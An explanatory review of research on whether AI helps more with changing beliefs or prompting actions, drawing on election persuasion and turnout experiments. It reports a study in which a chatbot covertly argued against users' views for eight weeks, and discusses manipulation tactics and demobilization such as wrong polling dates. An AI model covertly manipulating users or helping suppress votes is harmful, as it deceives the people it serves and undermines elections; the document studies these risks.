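# Manipulating beliefs or triggering actions: which one AI makes easier

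## Changing what people think and changing what they do

People can try to change what others believe or what they do. Campaigns, advertisers, charities, foreign governments and fraudsters have long done both. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the messages and hold the conversations for them. Whether LLMs help more with changing beliefs or with changing actions affects what researchers should test for and which kinds of misuse deserve the most worry.

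A voter who supports candidate A might get two text messages in the week before an election. One explains why candidate B would run the economy better, and the other gives the polling day as Wednesday when it is really Tuesday. The first sender succeeds if the voter comes to prefer B, while the second succeeds if the voter stays home on Tuesday, whatever they think of the candidates.

Belief-targeting is influence, like the argument about the economy, that is meant to change an opinion, attitude or candidate preference. Behavior-targeting is influence, like the wrong date, that is meant to produce one particular act or omission, whether or not any opinion changes. The act is often a low-cost action, one that takes the person little time, money or effort, such as a signature, a click or not voting. Mobilization is getting people who already agree to act. Demobilization is getting people not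 to act when they otherwise would have, and the wrong date is a crude example.

### Target and route

The definitions sort influence by what the sender wants to achieve, so giving a voter the wrong election date counts as changing what people do, even though it also changes a belief. The trick works only if the voter thinks the election is on Wednesday, but that belief is just a means of keeping them from voting. If the voter believes the wrong date but happens to vote early, the sender has gained nothing.

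The objection also applies in the other direction, since a campaign for B ultimately wants votes. But its message can win a vote only by changing a preference, and it leaves the voting itself to a person who was probably going to vote anyway. Some messages are harder to classify, such as "They're all crooks, why bother." If the sender's goal is to keep people from voting, that message targets behavior by changing an attitude.

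Some ways of changing what people do are much harder than others. Few people have feelings about which day the polls open, so one plausible sentence may be enough to mislead them, and checking an official website is enough to correct the mistake. A preference between candidates is harder to change because it usually rests on years of loyalty and habit. People can also be led to act without changing what they believe about the facts or which candidate they prefer, for example by a reminder, a form already filled in, or a friend who keeps asking.

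### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and nudging

These four words describe methods, each of which can be used to change beliefs or behavior. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behavior. It defines rational persuasion as openly offering relevant facts and sound reasons and leaving the person free to weigh them. Manipulation is harmful persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The study treats nudging separately, as a change to how a person's options are laid out, while coercion takes options away by force.

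Philosophers have not agreed on a definition this neat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the rival accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each covers some cases well and misses others. The trickery account covers giving voters a wrong polling date, but it misses a teenager nagging a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what is going on, yet nagging is a standard example of manipulation. Nudges are also contested. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, and philosophers dispute whether a surgeon who picks the wording for that reason has manipulated them.

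The pressure cases matter most here because pressure can change what someone does without changing what they think. The encyclopedia entry opens with ten tactics that a man named Irving might use to get a woman named Tonya to do X when she plans to do Y. Some work by changing her beliefs, such as exaggerating the advantages of X. Others, such as nagging or threatening to sulk, put pressure on her. If she gives in without being convinced, a researcher who measured only her attitudes would record a failure.

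So a message that targets behavior can be honest, like a text with the correct polling day, and one that targets beliefs can be deceptive, like a fabricated recording of a candidate taking a bribe. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish how often a model makes manipulative moves, which they call its propensity, from how much people's beliefs or behavior change afterwards, which they call its efficacy. A wrong polling date that fools no one counts toward the model's propensity but not its efficacy.

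### From opinion to act

Changing what people think does not always change what they do, so it matters which of the two is the target. Psychologists have spent decades measuring two gaps: the attitude–behavior gap, between what people favor and what they do, and the intention–behavior gap, between what they intend to do and what they do.

In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) pooled studies that measured people's attitudes or intentions first and their behavior later. Attitudes correlated with behavior at 0.30 across 426 studies, and intentions at 0.42 across 465. Squaring these correlations shows that attitudes statistically account for about 9% of the differences in behavior and intentions for about 18%, which leaves most of the differences unexplained.

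Experiments are more informative than correlations here because they can show what happens when somebody deliberately changes an attitude, which correlations can't. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 randomized experiments that strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people spread out on a scale) and behavior by 0.36, so a little over half of the change in intentions carried over to behavior. The loss looks smaller for attitudes. Conner and Norman cite a 2016 meta-analysis of 87 interventions that moved attitudes by 0.47 and behavior by 0.38.

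The second pair of figures shows what follows a change in attitude or intention, but not how hard that change is to produce, because both meta-analyses included only experiments in which the attitude or intention had already changed. The attitudes in this literature are also usually attitudes toward the act itself, as when people rate "my avoiding red meat" from bad to good. An opinion of a candidate, by contrast, is not an attitude toward the act of voting.

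*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviews meta-analyses from several disciplines. In Neuroscience News' *Predicting Human Behavior and How We Can Change It*, Albarracín says of interventions aimed at knowledge, general attitudes and beliefs, "They have negligible effects." Conner and Norman cite the same review for the finding that habits and attitudes toward specific behaviors are among the most effective targets. The two statements are compatible because changing people's views about a particular act is a fairly good way to change what they do, even though changing their general opinions is not.

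People's behavior can change even when their intentions barely do. In another 15 experiments, Webb and Sheeran found that intentions hardly moved (0.07) but behavior still changed by 0.20. Something other than a conscious decision changed the behavior, perhaps greater confidence or an easier way to act. Easy actions are probably especially open to this kind of influence. According to Conner and Norman, intentions predict behavior less well as the goal gets harder, though the evidence on perceived difficulty is mixed. Signing a form that is already on the screen takes very little effort. AI conversations may follow the same pattern. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports petition experiments in which the versions that shifted opinion most were not the ones that won the most signatures.

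### What a vote is worth

In an election, the effects of changing what people think and changing what they do can both be measured by the margin between two candidates. Converting someone who is certain to vote takes one vote from the opponent and adds one to your side, so the margin moves by 2, while adding or removing a voter moves it by 1. Kalla and Broockman make the same point in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, but add that the persuasion has to last through Election Day.

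A turnout operation has a further problem, which is that some of the people it reaches favor the wrong side. Say a share *p* of them favor yours. An extra voter drawn from this group adds 1 to your margin with probability *p* and subtracts 1 with probability 1 − *p*:

*p* × (+1) + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

Removing a voter has the opposite effect, worth 1 − 2*p*. In an evenly split group, both values are zero, so adding or removing voters accomplishes nothing, however many people are affected. Mobilization and demobilization therefore both depend on knowing which candidate people favor.

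Suppose a campaign converts 0.5% of 100,000 people who are all certain to vote. Each of the 500 conversions moves the margin by 2 votes, for a total of 1,000. Suppose instead that someone cuts turnout by 1 percentage point (pp) in a group of the same size where 80% favor the opponent. Each of the 1,000 lost voters moves the margin by 0.6 votes on average, because *p* is 0.2, for a total of 600. Demobilization affects twice as many people but moves the margin less.

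A change in turnout has to be 2 ÷ |2*p* − 1| times as large as a conversion rate to have the same effect, where *p* is the share of targeted voters who support one of the two sides. The factor is 2 with perfect targeting, about 3.3 when the targeted voters split 80–20, and 10 when they split 60–40.

This argument for worrying about beliefs assumes that everyone contacted will vote. If only 60% of them will, the same 0.5% conversion rate yields 600, equal to the demobilization. The calculation also assumes that the people who respond to a turnout message are split like the group as a whole, which they may not be. The wrong date also has an advantage in timing, because people have to believe it for only a single day, while a new preference has to last until the vote. Field experiments on persuasion in American general elections find average effects close to zero, so even a 0.5% conversion rate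 is not guaranteed, and the factor of 2 matters only if conversions happen.

### Why surveys and field trials give different answers

Whether researchers find a change in beliefs or actions depends heavily on how they look for it. In a survey experiment, they recruit participants, usually pay them, ask them to read a message or talk to a chatbot, and compare their answers with those of a control group. In a field experiment, they randomize who gets a message in a real setting and measure a real outcome, such as turnout in official voting records. Both measure a treatment effect, which is the average difference between people assigned to get the message and those who were not.

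*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with an older idea from the political scientist John Zaller. A person has to receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message, then measure whether they accept it. Outside the survey, people skip the ad, ignore the text or never bring up politics with their chatbot, and each person who does so pulls the average effect toward zero.

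Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert and open persuasion on the same pool of people. They built their own chatbot, gave participants four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. In the closing survey, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a bot that openly tried to change their minds, and the other chatted with a bot about something unrelated. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no ballot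 question, those shifts would be equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of that tenfold gap arose because four in ten people in the quiet-argument group never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to bring it up. The estimated effect on those who did get an argument was 0.068, double the overall figure but only about a fifth of 0.36. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. The effect probably also faded over time. It was 0.099 among users whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, although Velez and colleagues made that comparison after the fact and warn against reading it as causal.

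So the experiment compares a passing remark with a sustained argument, as well as comparing two settings. A company willing to argue openly could presumably get more than 0.034, but people would notice. On the other hand, the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably produced more openings than ordinary use would.

Nearly all the evidence on AI and political opinion comes from survey experiments, while the classic evidence on turnout comes from the field, so comparing the two can mislead. If a paid chat shifts opinion by 10 points and a mailing shifts turnout by 1 point, the gap mostly reflects the fact that people were paid to attend to the chat but not to the mailing. Measuring a real action inside a survey, such as signing a petition, doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers still paid for the attention that came before it.

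### The question in a form that evidence can answer

AI risk depends on AI uplift, which is what AI adds over the best method available without it at the same cost, rather than on how well a tactic works. A text giving the wrong polling date might keep many people at home, but a person can type it in ten seconds and send it in bulk with ordinary software, so a language model adds little. It could add more where the sender needs thousands of different messages, or a bot that answers when voters write back.

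For either target, the total effect of a fixed budget is roughly a product of four things:

people reached × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts until it counts × harm per changed opinion or act

The first factor covers exposure and how long people pay attention. In an election, the last factor is the expected change in the vote margin. It is 2 when someone certain to vote switches sides, and |2*p* − 1| when a voter is added or removed, where *p* is the probability that the person supports a given candidate. Uplift is the product of the factors with AI minus their product with the best alternative.

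Studies so far answer only part of this question. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost 48 to 74 dollars, compared with 100 dollars by traditional campaign methods, but added that the traditional methods were much easier to scale. That is a modest advantage for AI in changing beliefs, and the models tested are now well behind the frontier. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and found that AI moved people's agreement with a policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, or about one and a half times as far. In the same project, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

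These results are weak evidence that AI helps more with acts than with opinions, because they compare AI with different groups, debaters and canvassers, and all of the conversations took place with people who had agreed to have them. A fair test would hold the human competitor, the budget and the setting constant, change only the target, and compare the AI uplift for each, counting effect per person, exposure, persistence and harm per act.

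## Persuasion in American general elections

Judging what AI adds to political persuasion requires knowing how well campaigns can persuade voters without it. The best evidence on candidate preferences comes from American general elections, where campaigns have for two decades let political scientists randomize which voters get a letter, a phone call or a visit. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled those experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the average effect of such contact on people's choice of candidate is zero.

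The evidence that voters' minds cannot be changed applies only to familiar candidates with party labels in the last weeks of a campaign.

### Forty experiments and nine more

Kalla and Broockman looked for every study that credibly isolated how mail, phone calls, door-to-door canvassing, television, online ads or leaflets affected vote choice, and found 40. Where possible, they used the effect on people the campaign reached rather than on everyone it tried to reach, so unanswered doors and missed calls explain little of the result.

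The researchers' best guess was that campaign contact within two months of election day persuaded about one voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate they thought the literature could support was one in 175. Only two of the studies found a statistically significant effect, and the researchers heard of at least five more null results that nobody had written up.

The evidence was weakest for personal contact, where one would most expect persuasion to work. The eight existing studies of personal contact near an election found an average effect of −2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, which is too imprecise to settle much. So Kalla and Broockman ran nine more studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organization affiliated with the AFL-CIO labor federation. Seven were randomized experiments. The other two were difference-in-differences studies, which compare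 how opinions changed among voters the canvassers did and didn't reach. These require stronger assumptions than experiments do.

Ballots are secret, so the researchers had to survey voters about their choices. Working America first recruited voters for an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, to keep people from connecting it with the canvasser who came later. Canvassers then visited with either a persuasion script or a placebo script. The two scripts differed only after the intended voter came to the door, so the comparison included only people who had answered. In the persuasion script, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and whom they planned to vote for, then explained the candidates' records on that issue.

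Follow-up surveys typically asked about vote choice and opinions of each candidate, and the researchers combined the answers into one index. They counted 0.02 standard deviations on this index as one percentage point of the vote, which is correct for a race split 50–50. Opinions of a candidate usually change more easily than votes do, so using the index probably biases the results toward finding persuasion.

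The randomized estimates from the last two months of the 2016 campaign averaged −0.005 standard deviations, or about −0.25 percentage points (pp). With the earlier studies and the difference-in-differences results added, personal contact near a general election had an average effect of 0.58 pp (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). Impersonal contact, such as mail and ads, had an average effect of 0.28 pp (−0.27 to 0.83). Both intervals include zero, but they also include an effect of half a percentage point, which could decide a close race.

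Results based on official vote counts are similar to those from the surveys. In experiments that randomized whole precincts, the average effect was −0.02 percentage points. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) later ran a precinct-level experiment with digital ads that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and also found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

Incompetent canvassing doesn't explain the result either. Working America raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, and a separate canvass it ran in North Carolina in 2016 raised turnout by nearly 2 points. Because the same organization did both kinds of canvassing, persuasion and mobilization can be roughly compared. Kalla and Broockman estimate that persuasion would have produced fewer net votes than mobilizing supporters did. At their average persuasion effect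 of 0.58 pp, 100 conversations would move the margin by about 1.2 votes, compared with at most 2 for the turnout canvass. At the top of the confidence interval, though, persuasion would move it by 3.3 votes, so the data don't rule out that persuasion would have produced more.

### Why early persuasion fades

Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in general elections in two rare circumstances. One was when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and measured the effect immediately. The other was when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign had worked hard to find the voters who would care.

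Four studies bear on the early effects, because they measured them again later. The figures are percentage points of support.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television ads for Rick Perry, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
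| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

All four early effects were statistically significant and none of the later figures were. The television effect had gone within a week.

Kalla and Broockman attribute this to what voters hear from other sources. In June a campaign can tell people something new or remind them of something they had stopped thinking about. By November voters have heard the same facts, along with the counterarguments, from the news and the other side, and most people choose by party. Fewer Americans than before hold views that conflict with their party's, so fewer have a reason to vote for the other one. If this is right, the gap between the people contacted early and the control group could close without anyone forgetting anything, because the control group hears the same things later.

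Part of the fading may be a statistical artifact. The Ohio canvassers discussed both the presidential and Senate races, but in August they had moved opinion only on the Senate race. When an early estimate is high by chance, the next one will usually be lower, which looks just like decay. Kalla and Broockman warn that some of these results could be flukes. Still, the effect shrank in all four studies, and new contact near the election had no significant effect in any of the three places where researchers tested it.

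Decay matters less for requests to act immediately, since a petition signature collected in June still counts in November.

### Finding the voters who can be persuaded

The clearest example of the second exception comes from Oregon's 2008 Senate race. An abortion-rights group surveyed voters in advance and identified those who agreed with it, many of whom didn't realize that the Republican incumbent did not consistently share their view. The group sent only those voters a mailer correcting the mistake, which shifted their vote by 3.9 percentage points.

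Working America used an experiment to find persuadable voters. In North Carolina in 2016, its canvassers left flyers criticizing the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to move toward the Democrat and white voters seemed to move away. The organization had not expected this, and in response it took many white voters off its list.

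Kalla and Broockman report in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters about Candidates* that this kind of targeting produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. In a Senate race in another state, it produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations.

The researchers who estimated the average effect at zero also have evidence that persuasion can work when it targets the right people. This evidence is weaker than their evidence for the average, because the studies that followed up on the new targeting were the two that weren't randomized. In the journal article, the estimate for Ohio's presidential race is 2.75 percentage points, with an interval from 0.30 to 5.20. The race was also unusual, because Trump had broken with his party on many issues and Working America's canvassers stressed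 economic arguments that the Clinton campaign had mostly not used.

In both states, the hard part was knowing whom to talk to. Most voters don't answer surveys, and few campaigns can afford an experiment large enough to identify a responsive group. If AI could find these groups cheaply, for example by holding many conversations and learning who responds, it might help persuasion more than better wording would, though these studies didn't test that.

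### How much better one ad can be than another

Better wording is the more obvious benefit a language model could offer, and research on political ads gives some idea of how much it could matter. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports an experiment repeated in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Representative samples of Americans saw either campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then answered questions about the candidates. Across 49 ads and 34,000 people, the average ad moved opinion of the target candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

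Coppock and colleagues also checked whether the small average effect concealed large ones and found little sign that it did. Attack ads did about as well as promotional ones, and independents were no easier to persuade than partisans. But the article misreported the result of one check, a test of whether effects on vote choice differed across ads and groups of voters. It gave a p-value of 0.96, which would mean no hint of variation. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects this to 0.0961, still above the usual threshold of 0.05 but much closer to it.

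*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses enough data to detect variation in ads' effects. The company Swayable had tested 617 video ads on more than 500,000 people for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, and gave the researchers every experiment, whatever the result. The average ad moved vote choice by 0.8 percentage points in the 2020 presidential race. In races for lower offices, it moved vote choice by 1.2 points in 2020 and 2.3 in 2018. The true effects of individual ads varied around these averages with a standard deviation roughly half as large.

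Predicting which ads would do well was very hard. Hewitt and colleagues tested theories from academics and campaign consultants about tone, emotion, messengers and facts, and what worked in one election usually failed in the next. The one consistent result was that pushier ads raised a candidate's favorability more in both sets of 2020 races, though they did not have a larger effect on vote choice.

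This spread suggests a limit on what a better writer, human or AI, could achieve. Suppose a campaign makes 20 ads for a presidential race, tests them without error and runs the best one. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the best ad would move vote choice by about 1.4 points instead of 0.8. Those figures are for surveys taken right after viewing, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field. The estimate also assumes AI-written ads would fall within the range of effects that professionals' ads cover, and they might not.

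Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2021) find that large amounts of television advertising can affect close elections even though it has little effect on each viewer. Most field experiments would miss this effect because they measure one contact at a time.

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. The study included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users who kept the ads saw an average of 23 a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on opinions of Trump or on turnout. The Facebook ads improved the margin of the user's own party by an estimated 2 votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, so they could still have been worth their cost to the campaigns.

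The experiment offers little evidence about converting opponents, because Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's ads. On Facebook, 46% of the presidential ads people saw asked for donations, and only 26% tried to persuade. Yet removing the ads had no detectable effect on donations either. Allcott and colleagues could rule out that six weeks of ads had raised the share of people who gave by more than 0.49 percentage points.

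### Familiar candidates and unfamiliar questions

Voters might resist persuasion because they are loyal to their party, or because they already know so much about the candidates that one more message changes little. To help distinguish these explanations, Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, ran four survey experiments on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential race, when voters knew much more about Trump than about Biden. Messages about Biden had much larger effects than messages about Trump, whereas both should have failed if loyalty were the obstacle. Negative information about Trump lowered people's ratings of him on the subject in question but hardly changed their overall opinion of him. Specific, factual messages also worked much better than vague ones.

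If prior knowledge blocks persuasion, the zero effect shouldn't hold in contests that voters know little about. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact changed votes in primaries, where a party's voters choose its nominee, and in ballot measures, where voters decide a policy question directly. Neither gives voters a party label to go by. The North Carolina canvassers found a similar contrast when they left flyers for both the governor's race and a nonpartisan seat on the state Supreme Court. Support rose by about 9 points for the court candidate, while the rise of nearly 4 points in the governor's race was not statistically significant. Some people may have had the flyers in view when they filled in the survey, which would inflate both figures.

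The ads that Coppock and colleagues tested don't fit this pattern. They were no more effective during the primaries than during the general election, and their estimated effect on candidate favorability was slightly smaller. But the ads were about presidential contenders, and the viewers were a cross-section of Americans rather than people choosing their own party's nominee, so the study is a poor test of what happens in a primary for a local office.

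The estimate of zero supports the view that AI persuasion is a minor threat when it takes the form of conventional campaign messages in a presidential race in October. It does not show that turnout is the thing to protect instead. The evidence is much weaker support for dismissing AI persuasion in a mayoral primary, a referendum or a debate over a policy most people have never thought about. Universal basic income, which Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued about, is closer to a referendum question than to a choice between Clinton and Trump. Evidence from other countries is thin. Allcott and colleagues list one study of Facebook ads about incumbents' performance in Mexican municipal elections. It estimated an effect of 23 votes per 1,000 ad views, compared with fewer than 1 in each of the American studies, but the standard error is 14, so the true figure could be zero.

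An average across general elections is also a poor guide to the worst case, because someone who wants to change votes can choose which election to target. They could pick a primary with little news coverage, where ordinary canvassers with a fixed script have moved voters by several points.

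## Getting people to vote

Turnout is easier to measure than vote choice because US records of who voted are public. Political scientists have run hundreds of field experiments on it since 1998. Most are fairly pure tests of behavior-targeting, though voting takes more effort than a click or a signature.

Gerber and Green (2016), in *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, trace the modern series of field experiments on turnout back to their 1998 study in New Haven, Connecticut. They compared three ways of asking people to vote. A visit from a canvasser raised turnout by 8 percentage points among the people the canvassers spoke to, and each piece of mail raised it by 0.5 points. A call from a commercial phone bank had no effect. Researchers have since put much of their effort into looking for wording that would make the cheaper methods work better.

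### Being watched

Gerber and Green found that the most effective messages told people their voting was being watched. Before a 2006 primary in Michigan, they and Christopher Larimer sent four mailers, each to 20,000 households, and sent nothing to another 100,000. The first mailer reminded people that voting is a civic duty. The second added that researchers would check whether they voted. The third, "Self," listed which members of the household had voted in recent elections and promised an updated list after the primary. The fourth, "Neighbors," also listed the voting records of other people on the block.

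Turnout in the control group was 29.7%. The civic-duty mailer raised it by 1.8 percentage points, the Self mailer by 4.9 and the Neighbors mailer by 8.1, about as much as a canvasser's visit in New Haven. All four mailers made the same appeal, so the difference between the civic-duty and Neighbors mailers comes from telling people that others would know whether they voted. The mailers did not depend on changing people's opinions of the candidates.

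The effect depends on the election and on who seems to be asking people to vote. In a Wisconsin governor's election with very high turnout, a Neighbors mailer raised turnout by only 1 percentage point overall, but by 3 points among people who otherwise voted about 30% of the time. A partisan version of the Self mailer, which told people to vote because of the harm Republicans would do in power, had no effect. Gerber and Green suggest that an ordinary partisan appeal doesn't make people think about civic duty or what others expect of them.

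Some recipients of the Michigan-style mailers were furious, so researchers looked for gentler versions. Costas Panagopoulos invited people in New Jersey to join an "honor roll" of neighbors with perfect voting records, which raised turnout by 2.3 percentage points among Black and Hispanic voters and by 1.3 points among unmarried women. He also thanked people for having voted before, which raised turnout by about 2.4 points in each of three elections. In one of them, a thank-you note that didn't mention the person's voting record worked just as well, so these mailers can't work only by making people feel watched.

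AI adds little to a postcard like the Neighbors mailer, which needs only a public voter file and a mail merge. The main drawback has been anger at the sender, which would matter less to an anonymous sender.

### Making a plan

Another approach is based on the idea that people fail to vote because they never plan when and how they will do it. David Nickerson and Todd Rogers tested this with phone calls in an experiment on about 287,000 people before a 2008 presidential primary. Callers asked people whether they intended to vote, then asked some of those who said yes what time they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. The full script raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among the people reached, and the three planning questions accounted for 2.1 of those points.

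The gain came mostly from people who were the only eligible voter in their household, for whom the script raised turnout by 9.1 percentage points. Nickerson and Rogers suggest that people who live with other voters probably have a plan already. This is plausible, but they hadn't predicted the result and only came up with the explanation after seeing the data.

Later results were weaker. Gerber and Green cite two studies in which planning calls had negligible effects, and one in which a planning mailer raised turnout by 0.5 percentage points. That mailer also thanked people for voting, so the planning may not have caused even that small increase. Planning questions require a reply, so they suit a conversation, including one with a chatbot, better than a letter.

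### Reminders and social norms

Most messages to voters simply urge them to vote, without using surveillance or planning. *Nongovernmental Campaign Communication Providing Ballot Secrecy Assurances Increases Turnout* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) cites a pooled estimate from 79 experiments that ordinary nonpartisan mail raises turnout by 0.194 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.106 to 0.282). In the paper's own trial, letters assuring people that their vote was secret raised turnout by about 1 percentage point among 281,929 registered people who had never voted. A more standard appeal did about as well, so the assurance may have added nothing.

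Bare mailed reminders of an upcoming election have so little effect on turnout that researchers use them as a placebo. Email is no better, as Nickerson found negligible effects in thirteen experiments on almost a quarter of a million people.

Text messages do slightly better. *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) describes the largest published experiment, which covered about 7.1 million people in the 2018 midterms. Texts from the nonprofit Vote.org raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per thousand people. Katherine Haenschen, one of the researchers, says the messages had to mention Election Day and the social side of voting to raise turnout. Texts that only promoted early voting led people to vote sooner but didn't increase the number who voted.

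Texts may work better in countries where voters receive fewer of them, though the evidence is thin. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (2024) reports a nationwide Finnish trial in which reminders raised turnout by 0.9 percentage points among people aged 18 to 29. PoliSciData's *Small Text Message Boosts Turnout; Half the Gain Spills to Households* describes a Swedish trial with more than three million people in which half of the gain came from people who lived with the recipients, which trials that count only the recipients' votes would miss.

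During the 2010 midterms, Robert Bond and colleagues worked with Facebook to separate the effect of a reminder to vote from that of a social norm. Some users saw a banner announcing Election Day, with a link to their polling place and an "I Voted" button. Others saw the same banner with the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. The plain banner had no effect on turnout, while the one with friends' faces raised it by 0.39 percentage points.

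The estimate from this experiment, often called the 61-million-person experiment, is less precise than the name suggests, because the researchers could match only about one user in ten to voting records. That left around 60,000 people in the control group, and in a group that size, chance can easily move the turnout rate by 0.2 points. The effect on friends was apparently larger than the direct effect. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) gives the original estimates as about 60,000 extra votes from people who saw the message and 280,000 through their networks. Jason Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant rise in voting among both people who saw the message and their close friends.

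Only the owner of a social network can put a button like that in everyone's feed. Outsiders have to buy ads, which have had no measurable effect on turnout. In 2012, researchers assigned about 365,000 people to see ads from the youth voting group Rock the Vote and an equal number to a control group. Turnout was 56.5% in both groups.

Prerecorded calls are about as weak. Kling and Stratmann (2016), in *The Efficacy of Political Advertising*, cite a pooled estimate that they raise turnout by 0.156 percentage points, or one extra voter for every 641 people called, which is not statistically different from zero. Kling and Stratmann suspected that one call was too few, so before the 2014 midterms they called likely Republican voters in six states one, three or six times. Three calls raised turnout by a statistically significant 0.65 points. One call raised it by 0.219 points, which was not significant,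 and six calls had little effect.

After adjusting for differences between precincts, Kling and Stratmann also report larger effects, up to 4.43 pp, among people who answered another call after the election. That figure is less trustworthy because the earlier calls could have changed who answered the later one, and because adjusting for location shouldn't change the result of a randomized comparison very much.

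### How much contact is worth in a real election

In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen reanalyzed 240 American field experiments. They separated general elections in even-numbered years, which get the most attention, from primaries, local contests and special elections. Effects on turnout were 33% to 76% smaller in the general elections. The figures below are in percentage points.

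| Method | Quieter elections | Even-year general elections | Effect measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | 4.58 | 3.05 | people reached |
| Calls from volunteers | 3.62 | 2.28 | people reached |
| Calls from paid callers | 1.66 | 0.74 | people reached |
| Social-pressure mail | 2.45 | 1.38 | everyone targeted |
| Other mail | 0.46 | 0.28 | everyone targeted |
| Texts from strangers | 0.58 | 0.22 | everyone targeted |
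| Texts from a group the person signed up with | too few studies | 0.68 | everyone targeted |
| Prerecorded calls | 0.58 | too few studies | everyone targeted |

The last column matters because canvassers usually reach only 25 to 30% of the people on their list. In a general election, their 3.05-point effect therefore falls to 0.8 or 0.9 points per person targeted. By 2018, professional phone centers were reaching about 6% of the people they called, down from 36% in 1997. At that rate, paid calls add only about 0.04 points per person called. A social-pressure mailer does better per person targeted than any of the live conversations.

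Several of these estimates rest on little data. Only five experiments tested social-pressure mail in general elections. Only 40 of the 240 experiments took place in presidential election years, when ordinary mail had an average effect of 0.05 percentage points (−0.24 to 0.33).

Campaigns have struggled to have good conversations with large numbers of people, and AI might help with this. Gerber and Green describe an experiment where four commercial phone banks each called more than 100,000 voters with the same friendly script. Two specialized in political or fundraising calls, and they raised turnout by 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points among the people they spoke to. The other two handled all kinds of clients and raised it by only 0.2 points. Phone banks are paid for each person they reach, so their callers have an incentive to rush.

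An AI caller could speak patiently to everyone at little extra cost. If the quality of the conversation explains the difference between the phone banks, AI could add more to calls than it does to postcards. But people would still have to pick up the phone, and they might feel less obliged to vote after telling a machine that they plan to than after telling a person.

### Why effects shrink

In a 1984 study of 60 students at Ohio State University, asking students to predict whether they would vote seemed to raise their turnout by more than 20 percentage points. The same researchers repeated the experiment in two more elections and found no effect. A later experiment about ten times the size of the original found an effect of −0.1 percentage points, and two others found effects of about 2 points, but none of these three results was statistically significant.

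With 60 students, almost any effect much smaller than 20 points would have looked like chance. If the true effect is modest, a study that small can produce a significant result only by greatly overestimating it. If journals prefer significant results, the published studies will mostly overestimate the effect, even if every researcher is honest.

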